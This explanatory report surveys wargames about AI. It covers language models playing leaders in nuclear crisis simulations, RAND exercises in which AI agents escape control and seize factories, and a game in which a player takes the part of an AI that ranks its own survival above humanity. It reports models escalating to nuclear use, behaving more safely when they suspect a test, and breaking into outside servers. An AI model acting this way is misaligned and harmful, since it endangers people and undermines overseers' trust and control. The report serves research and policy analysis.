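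CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The experiment is too small to support that, since a comparison of 29 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The two groups differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI. Nobody had to respond in seconds to an autonomous weapon, so the result does not contradict RAND's finding about machine speed. The experiment suggests that ignorance of a rival's AI is more dangerous once fighting has begun, and CSIS reasonably recommends that rivals start discussing their systems before any fighting starts.

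The players' ideas for slowing the crisis down were also risky. Some who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, to give people on both sides more time. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old information. CSIS adds that blinding a rival could set off a "dead hand", an automated system like the one the Soviet Union built to launch its nuclear weapons.

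The Hoover game, which had far more players, suggests another condition for restraint. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They varied the AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, and found that neither affected the human teams' decisions. The decisions did differ depending on whether teams were told, after the misfire, that China wanted to escalate or to keep things as they were. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed small effects, but the experts seem to have paid more attention to China's intentions than to how good the weapon was.

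If that is right, a forged statement by a leader could do more damage than a false report about a weapon, because it would distort the information players relied on most. For the same reason, a believable message that the other side does not want a war should help, even after an AI weapon has killed people.

Teams that took aggressive actions in the first move had a 94% chance of taking aggressive actions in the second, compared with 65% for teams that began with calming actions. The difference probably reflects the people on each team as much as any effect of their earlier decisions. Even 65% is high, given that the President had told every team to avoid escalating the crisis. But that instruction came third, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the carrier group.

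Players were most willing to work with a rival when they saw AI itself as the greater danger. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted an understanding with China held this view, as did those in Robot Insurgency who wanted China's help against the rogue AI. The Robot Insurgency players also knew by then that China was not to blame, a reassurance that players in Cyber Surprise never got.

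## What happens when language models play the national leaders?

In the games described so far, people made the decisions and AI was part of the problem they faced. Researchers have also run games in which a language model plays the president, to test how it might behave if a government relied on it. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the US military reportedly began evaluating five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023, and several companies were building decision systems for the military based on such models.

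AI players can also finish hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months for a few dozen, according to a War on the Rocks article by Dustin League and William Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. But playing more games only reduces random variation. If a model leans towards force, a thousand games will measure that lean precisely without showing whether a human leader would share it.

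### One turn, step by step

An influential early design comes from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight invented nations, named after colours, each have a short history and goals loosely based on those of a real country. The same language model plays all eight for 14 turns, each standing for a day. A turn works like this:

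1. A program sends each nation's player a prompt. It explains the player's role, describes the eight nations, reports what has happened so far and lists 27 possible actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack.
2. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chooses up to three actions, with a target for each. It can also send messages to other nations.
3. The program reveals all the moves at once and changes figures such as military capacity by a fixed amount for each action.
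4. A second language model, always GPT-3.5, acts as a kind of referee. It summarises the consequences, and the program puts this summary into the next day's prompts.

The prompt told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

After the game, the researchers calculated an escalation score. They sorted the actions into six levels of severity, from 1 to 6, and gave an action at level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4. A peace move therefore scores −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation's score for the day is the sum of its actions' scores, and the researchers averaged this across the eight nations.

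That average can hide the most important event of the day. Suppose one nation launches a nuclear attack and the other seven each posture once. The score is (60 + 7 × 4) / 8 = 11. A day on which nobody attacks but all eight nations each posture three times scores higher, at 12. So it is better to look separately at the nuclear attacks, which Rivera and colleagues also reported.

### The 2024 studies

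Rivera and colleagues tested five models in ten games each from three starting points: a neutral world, one in which a nation had just invaded another, and one in which a nation had just carried out a cyberattack. These are the results from the neutral world:

| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 7.08% |
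| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% |

GPT-4-Base launched about 17 times as many nuclear attacks per game as GPT-3.5, yet its average score was slightly lower. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the training that teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harm, and it does not represent the models companies release to the public.

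All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly calmed down over the 14 days. Military capacity rose in every set of games. In some games the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict these jumps. However, most of the increases between the first and last days were too small to rule out chance. The neutral world was not entirely peaceful, because the organisers had given some nations conflicting goals.

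Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues had human players to compare with the models, because their experts had played the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate whole teams of six, including the discussion, in 80 games for each set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models did not imitate people better.

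The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting automatically. After a calming first move, the simulated teams turned aggressive in the second between 73% and 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the experts. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the President's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list.

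In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. The researchers call this "farcical harmony". They described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but the change had no significant effect on what the teams did.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

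In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do, which can be a lie, and then chooses what it will actually do. It picks from 30 actions that run from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, and it sees a description of each but no number for its severity. The program reveals both choices together and generally shifts territory towards the side that escalated more. A side that gains enough territory wins at once. Nuclear moves also carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that makes the action one to three steps more severe, and the opponent isn't told that it was an accident.

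At least one side reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack in 16 (76%). The 95% figure appears to count every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two more severe actions that are threats, so the share of games in which a side actually used a nuclear weapon may be a little lower. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and accidents turned less severe choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war in the other two.

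The models had eight ways to make a concession, starting with a symbolic gesture, but never used any of them. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Payne found large differences between the models. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it often went further than it had said. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical nuclear level in only one of six games and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. In one game against Gemini, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into all-out war.

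Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. That seems right, but the deadline may not have been the only cause. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, and two of these made nuclear use sound almost necessary. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In the other, the nuclear taboo existed "for good reason" but all options had to be considered. The remaining two scenarios, a contest over minerals and a standoff resembling the Berlin crises, were less extreme, and GPT-5.2 still reached the nuclear level and won all four of its games in them. This supports Payne's explanation, although in the minerals scenario the side with more territory at the deadline would take everything.

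### A warning, or a result of the set-up?

Rivera and colleagues treat these games as a warning about the military use of AI. They say that unpredictable escalation is unacceptable when the stakes are so high, and Stanford HAI relayed their advice that policymakers be cautious. Payne doesn't think anyone is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in the analysis that leads up to decisions.

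Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls for restrictions are premature. They reran Rivera's neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed only how they used it. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking it to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%, and it then launched no nuclear attacks. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

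Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training because they expected it to escalate readily and be hard to control. But its escalation score before any changes was 6.4, lower than the 9.8 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4, so the test was probably easier than they intended. The test still shows that a few sentences can greatly change a model's behaviour. A careless or aggressive user could presumably make a model more likely to escalate just as easily.

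League and Dawson suspect that the goals organisers give players contribute to nuclear use. In the first two cases of their game, the players set their own goals and avoided war. They carried out nuclear demonstrations in the first case but not in the second, even though one side had received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use came only in the third case, when the organisers gave that side a goal.

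The rules of Payne's game may have had a similar effect. A side that concedes while its opponent presses on loses territory, and if it loses enough territory it loses the game, so the models' refusal to concede may show that they understood what the game rewarded. Even some of their apparent personality came from the briefing. In its reasoning, Gemini often described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but Payne's profile of one of the two leaders already called that leader unpredictable. But the rules can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 still held back in the games without deadlines even though it kept losing them.

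The clearest evidence that the set-up matters comes from GPT-5.2, which three teams tested in 2026 with very different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs. In Touchent's game, the model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, its leaders expected it to win, and a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Payne's results for GPT-5.2 fell between these extremes.

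Part of the gap between Jensen's figure and Payne's arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had a separate 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%. That is well short of Payne's 95%, but it shows how a choice that looks rare in a questionnaire can become common in a long crisis.

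Jensen and colleagues also found that models made nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, much more often than they used the weapons. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the country being advised was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy. But when the researchers asked the same question about escalation five times, with the options in a different order, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, so one run of one question is weak evidence about a model.

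Another possible cause is the list of actions. If half the options are military, a model that would have suggested something else may pick one of them. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, but most of their suggestions across all the topics were close to an option on the list. This is some evidence that the lists did not create the preference for force. But it comes from single questions, and a list might matter more over 20 turns.

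Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or stopping a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the training text.

Touchent's experiment indirectly supports this. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch. It launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the English prompt and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral concerns and the lives lost, which the prompt never mentioned.

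The goal, rules and options were identical in those two conditions, so they cannot explain the difference. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons in the training text may well explain it, but Touchent could not inspect that text. Safety training could also work differently in different languages. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so whatever causes the effect does not work on all of them.

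A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a game. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in a board game. Presenting the crisis as a game may make models less cautious. That cannot fully explain why models choose nuclear strikes, because Rivera's models launched them even after being told that the consequences would be real.

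Recognising a test can also make a model more careful. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, three models behaved unsafely less often when their reasoning raised the possibility of a test. One of them behaved unsafely 24% of the time when it raised that possibility and 39% of the time when it did not. In another case, a model recognised that the environment was simulated and considered that refusing might be the right answer, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. It is therefore hard to say whether awareness of a game makes models' behaviour in these wargames more or less alarming than it would be in real use.

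Abstraction may also contribute to escalation. The historical study of RAND's two Cold War Games suggested that players escalate more easily when a game hides the human suffering war causes. For this reason, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested how models make military decisions, used realistic conflicts and morally significant targeting choices. Payne's game, which scores a nuclear crisis by territory, is more abstract.

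### The experiment that would help

League and Dawson propose a simple way to separate two of these explanations. Researchers would take one version of one model and one scenario, and vary only whether the organisers set the goals and whether the players choose from a list. They estimate that this would need a few hundred runs. They had not done it when they published the proposal in September 2026, and the existing games fill in only part of the comparison:

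| | Players choose from a list | Players write their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisers set the goal** | Payne: tactical nuclear level or higher in 20 of 21 games | League and Dawson's third case: nuclear use |
| **Players set their own goals** | No comparable game | League and Dawson's first two cases: no war |

The cases in the right-hand column suggest that a goal can lead to nuclear use even without a list of actions, but each had only a few runs. The two columns also come from different games with different models, so the proposed experiment would use the same game and model throughout. The goal would be the likely cause if the model escalated only when it had a set goal, while the model itself would be a more likely cause if it escalated in all four conditions.

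The experiment could easily include a third comparison, between a model told it is playing a game and one told the crisis is real. Testing Panda and Reddie's explanation would be more expensive, because it would require training two copies of a model on different writing about strategy and having both play the same games.

The evidence so far favours the view that goals, rules and prompts strongly affect how often models escalate, so Payne's 95% shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of AI. But a military staff would also give a model an objective, a deadline and a list of options, so a model that becomes dangerous only under those conditions would still be dangerous in military use. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system with the instructions, documents and tools it will have in service, which makes more sense than arguing about whether language models in general are aggressive.

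### Models as opponents, referees and stand-ins

A model can also play against people. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries face ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the crisis, which began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model had instructions to weigh the priorities of several Russian institutions against the risk of escalation and to make one national decision each turn.

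When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor, and ordered undersea operations that Russia could deny. The NATO players then disagreed about whether to keep pressing or to hold back and avoid losing the public argument. Organisers want a red team largely to create this kind of dilemma.

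The attachés recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited military pressure as typical of Russia. Four outside experts on Russia also reviewed the model's play. Their main complaint was that it was too rational. One called it logical and measured, qualities that he or she said are not always associated with the Kremlin. Another said that Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the model hardly ever did. The model never made a direct nuclear threat.

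Payne's models, by contrast, made nuclear threats all the time. The most likely reason is that the Arctic prompt penalised escalation, as Wolfe acknowledges, while Payne's rules rewarded it. The choice of model may have mattered too, since GPT-4 was also among the calmer players in Rivera's games.

The Arctic model also made factual mistakes. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for one. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Players and experts also complained that it didn't explain its choices well enough for anyone to work out what Russia wanted. No human team played Russia for comparison, so the exercise can't show whether specialists would have done better, though they could at least have answered questions about their reasoning afterwards.

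Models can also referee. In Rivera's games, the researchers fixed the main effects of each action in advance, and GPT-3.5 only summarised the consequences. Snow Globe, the program for text-based games mentioned earlier, can let a model do the whole job. This saves a lot of work, but a model may steer the story towards events in its training data. League and Dawson saw this tendency in AI players during a set of Napoleonic wargames, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A referee with the same tendency would be a particular problem in a game about AI, where the organisers want to explore unprecedented events.

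Panda and Reddie would rather use models to help a human referee, for example by checking whether an unusual move makes sense. They also suggest using models to draft injects, prepare answers to players' likely questions, and search the notes for moments when players' reasons did not match their decisions. In all of these uses, researchers would still be studying the human players.

Using models to replace missing players is harder to defend. An organiser who needs a cautious diplomat and an aggressive general could describe both to a model, but Lamparth and colleagues found that such descriptions made no significant difference, even when they were extreme. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a simulated team's decisions are mainly evidence about the model used.

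League and Dawson think that future decision-makers may well be teams of people and AI systems, and that wargames should study both together. Jensen and colleagues also want experiments on how people and models interact. A leader may ignore a model's advice, follow it without much thought or use it to justify a decision already made. A game between two models cannot show which of these is most likely.

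## What do exercises about AI outside human control show?

In exercises about loss of control, the AI acts without human approval, unlike a language model that recommends a nuclear strike to a person who can refuse. RAND's Robot Insurgency begins after AI agents have escaped control, and the players must decide how the US government should respond. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, runs a game that begins while people can still prevent such an escape, and one player plays the AI.

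### An attack with no known culprit

Robot Insurgency opens with the cyberattack described earlier, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports of similar attacks around the world. Players learn only in the second turn, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. By then the agents are taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months in 2025. It invited people from the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Defense, the Treasury and Commerce, and some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries. The organisers mixed AI specialists with officials who had no technical background because both might make policy in a real crisis. They focused on loss of control because the danger might be very large, though they acknowledged that its form was unclear. The four runs are therefore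 evidence of what experienced people would want to do if told that AI agents had taken over factories, but not evidence that AI agents could do so.

The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players in all four sessions wanted the United States to get better at attributing such attacks quickly.

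Until investigators know who attacked, acting against the most likely suspect isn't always the best choice. Suppose advisers think there is a 60% chance that China attacked and a 40% chance that a rogue AI did (the numbers are invented). Mobilising against an innocent China could start a war and would lose the partner most needed against the AI. Seeking help from a guilty China would give it time to prepare its next move. If the first mistake is twice as bad as the second, mobilising has an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and seeking help has one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so seeking help is the better choice even though China is the more likely attacker. An adviser who expects an invasion of Taiwan would weigh the two mistakes differently and could reach the opposite conclusion from the same intelligence. Players therefore also needed to agree on which mistake would be worse.

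Players also wanted to know where the AI agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. AI attacks since the exercises have had very different origins. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. An investigator who knew only that an Anthropic model had carried out an attack would not know whether a foreign government had ordered it or nobody had.

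These cases also suggest that players could rehearse advising the country an AI model came from. All four of RAND's groups advised a country under attack, but the models in these incidents were American. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) describes how news that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers broke during President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. If the servers had been Chinese, American officials would have had to convince Xi that nobody in their government had ordered the attack. A playbook for that conversation would also be useful, and a game could test it by asking experts on China whether they believed the explanation.

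### What players would do whoever was responsible

Players thought some steps were worth taking whatever the source of the attack. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications. They also wanted to isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and to draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

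Some of these responses, which RAND calls "no-regret", could do harm. Little is lost if a plan goes unused, but isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital or a payment system, and the government might later learn that the attackers had never been there. Players expected their emergency measures to have serious effects on society and the economy, and wanted estimates of those effects before acting.

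In every session, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the United States could do so on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to protect or unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. To do better, officials would need to know which robots and control systems are in use across the country, and they would need help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are abroad.

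Some players wanted shutdown switches built physically into machines, in case the attackers had compromised the software. Physical switches might matter in a case like the Arizona scenario, where engineers could shut down the runaway scheduler only through the scheduler itself. But players in two sessions raised security and civil rights concerns about putting switches into a huge number of products. Anyone who gained control of a remote switch could turn off the machines it was meant to protect, a problem engineers can work on without waiting for another exercise.

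Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming led players to favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Players in Cyber Surprise were also willing to act without knowing who had attacked them. Leaders may not wait for better information, so quickly assessing whether an attack can be repeated might slow a crisis as much as identifying who launched it.

Once players knew they faced a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Such weapons damage electronics, so they could also destroy infrastructure the players were trying to save.

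Some of the players' other wishes conflicted as well. They wanted to capture copies of the AI for study, but destroying the computers it ran on would make that harder. At least some players in every session thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and wanted a playbook for developing it during the crisis. That work would need data centres, perhaps including some that their colleagues wanted to isolate. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos, and a back channel for asking China for help. A government could do all of these to some extent but would have to decide which came first, and the next version of the exercise could make players choose.

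In two sessions, players also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message, which is hard to prepare without first deciding what people should do.

Most of these proposals concern the response to an escape, because the exercise begins after one. RAND has also studied such emergencies without a game. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend protecting models and the techniques behind them from theft, and designing systems to be secure from the start. A player who has just heard that rogue agents are taking over factories has little reason to bring up such measures, so how often players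 mention a measure is a poor guide to how much funding it deserves.

### RAND's 26 further games

RAND's synthesis on loss of control draws on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Its five scenarios are Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. Robot Insurgency is not included, so the synthesis adds different crises and settings rather than more games about the Los Angeles attack.

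It also uses a broader idea of control than Robot Insurgency does. RAND describes the subject as a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. A government could lose control of an economy while every AI system in it did exactly what its owner asked, so the 26 games can't all be treated as tests of how people respond to a rogue AI. The broader view usefully brings in companies and civil society, whose help the Robot Insurgency players said they would need.

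Some of the Robot Insurgency findings recur in other RAND reports on different crises. Attribution also came too slowly in the seven games about societal warfare. Like the Robot Insurgency players, RAND recommends faster attribution and partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. The games also showed that state and local officials in the United States might face the attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved.

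The need for people in government who understand AI also came up in exercises about different crises. Robot Insurgency players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, but noted that most AI experts work in the private sector. Some wanted a team inside government, and others preferred a standing arrangement with the AI companies. After its economic games, which included Business and Civil Society, RAND recommended that governments be able to evaluate advanced AI independently instead of relying on the companies' own reports.

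The break-ins of July 2026 support both views. The developers revealed what their models had done, and they were probably in the best position to find out. But no one had died, and a company whose model had killed 26 people might be slower to come forward because it would face lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges. An arrangement with the companies would be quicker to set up, but the government would still need enough expertise to check what they said.

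Similar needs came up in very different crises, so no single scenario can account for all of them. That is a reason to take them seriously, but RAND ran all of these games with the same method, so agreement with an exercise designed by someone else would be stronger evidence.

### When a player takes the part of the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise differs from RAND's in most respects. Players represent people and groups with influence over AI, such as the American President, AI companies, foreign governments and the AI safety community. Each half-hour round covers a few months, and a facilitator guides the story. An adaptation for people working on animal welfare had four rounds and took three hours. The game assumes that AI advances at the rapid pace forecast in *AI 2027* unless the players slow it down, and players work out how to respond.

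Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the rogue AI in the conference-room game described earlier. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably behave as intended. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity if the two conflicted. It then became more capable each round, including at training its successors. Adler acknowledged that a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would probably make better plans than he could.

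Because dice determine the AI's values, the person playing it can't simply choose to make it good or evil. If the result stays secret, the other players also have to decide how far to trust the AI without knowing its values, as real governments and companies do. But the organisers set the odds of each result, which affects how often the game ends badly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans lose 80% of the games in which the AI has dangerous values and 10% of the others. If half the possible rolls produce dangerous values, humans will lose 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of games. If only a fifth do, they will lose 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, even though they play no better. Anyone counting the outcomes of such games should therefore report them separately for each kind of AI.

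A participant in two variants of the game has described the results. In the first, called Plan A, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

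The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, China knew that the United States would probably win the race if talks failed, so it had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it for fear of opposing the United States. In the second game, the United States was ahead and didn't want to stop, and China had nothing comparable to offer it.

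This explanation is plausible, and the design behind it is good. Many games show that governments that respond slowly or foolishly end up in trouble, which few people would dispute. These two variants gave one government good judgement from the start to test whether that was enough. But two plays can't establish that only the United States could lead a pause. In the second game, the AI player drew from a range of good, bad and mixed goals and got an AI that strongly sought power within some ethical limits. A friendlier draw might have changed the ending. The story also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and another person involved in the game thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly.

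Other developments in the second game came from the players' decisions and are easier to assess. Conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, then became even more important. Suppose the world has as much computing power as Taiwan can produce in 40 months. A month's output adds 2.5% to the total. If strikes destroy three quarters of the existing stock, the same output adds 10%. A government that used such strikes to slow a rival would therefore make Taiwan more worth fighting over. This arithmetic also holds outside the game, so the result is useful even though it comes from a single play.

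There was also a power struggle inside an American AI company, which made it important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what to do. A company could decide in advance who may change those instructions in an emergency and whether one executive can do it alone, and a regulator could ask to see those rules.

Players representing leaders also came to depend on AI advisers, because anyone who refused their advice would have fallen behind. The participant concluded that developers should be especially careful to limit their systems' influence over users, but was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game. The game could not test this, because no player was superhumanly persuasive.

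A reader of the participant's account objected that the game had too few AIs. Copies of the same model can have different instructions, so the real world might contain thousands or millions of AIs with different goals. Someone involved in the game replied that the players had tried to represent this, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The AIs at one company made up about 20% of the world's total at first and more than half at one point, and the five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. A small game can reasonably focus on those groups, but their dominance depends partly on what companies decide to release. The leading company kept its best model to itself in one phase of the game, while the public had access to the most advanced AI in another, though this access made little difference to the result.

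### What a scripted AI cannot teach

The AI in Robot Insurgency is scripted, so RAND can compare the responses of its four groups, all of which wanted to shut down infected machines and work with China. Two plays of the AI Futures exercise are harder to compare because they may have little in common beyond the rules. A script is also better for finding out which tools officials lack in the first days of an emergency, because no one has to guess how an AI would behave before the discussion can begin.

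A scripted AI can't respond to players, so RAND's players never learned whether a targeted shutdown would have worked. They asked for a psychological analysis of the agents, but there was nothing to analyse because the agents had no known motives and didn't communicate. A human playing the AI has goals and can answer a question, offer a deal or take advantage of a quarrel between governments. That forces the other players to decide whether to negotiate and whom to trust. Their decisions are more useful evidence than the AI's moves, which depend on one person's imagination and a roll of the dice.

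The AI Futures exercise also has someone play China. In RAND's exercise, no one played China, so no one could refuse to help or set conditions. All four RAND groups wanted China's help, which shows that American officials and analysts would probably ask for it. In the two AI Futures variants, the players had to negotiate, and they reached a deal only when the stronger country wanted one. That is a reason to prepare, before a crisis, the back channel that RAND's players asked for, while both governments can still discuss what each would want in return.

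Organisers could combine the two designs. Every group would start with the same attack and intelligence, and commit to a response. A small team of AI and cybersecurity experts would then decide how the agents reacted, based on goals fixed before play and hidden from the other players, and a separate player would decide China's responses. RAND could still compare the groups' first decisions, and the players would see the results of their advice.

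## Do these exercises predict what later happens?

Nobody can yet compare RAND's players with officials facing a real rogue AI. But researchers have tested role-play on ordinary conflicts, such as strikes and takeover bids, whose outcomes they knew and the players did not. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then in New Zealand, did much of this work. His first paper opens with the New Zealand power company Contact Energy, which around 1999 had its executives play the managers of rival generators to see how a new electricity market would behave. The executives ignored the result because it was so unlike what they believed. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future" and that the company had suffered for ignoring it.

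### Role-play against expert judgement

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green used six real conflicts and disguised most of them. Participants got a description of a conflict and a list of three to six decisions that might have ended it. Some, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Other participants, also mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups, and the decision each group reached counted as its forecast.

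In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Players read about their own role first, then about the dispute. The two sides arranged their own meetings, and had to accept the mediator if they didn't settle within half an hour. At the end they matched their agreement to an option on the list, and 18 of the 22 groups chose the one that had really happened.

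Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one in which the players had no opponent to deal with. These are the shares of correct forecasts for the resulting eight:

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over funding | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
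| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Two American phone companies, over a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers at British Steel, over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| A New Zealand employee and her manager, over pay | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
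| Nurses and their management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Few people would have expected this result. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics and police educators, how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

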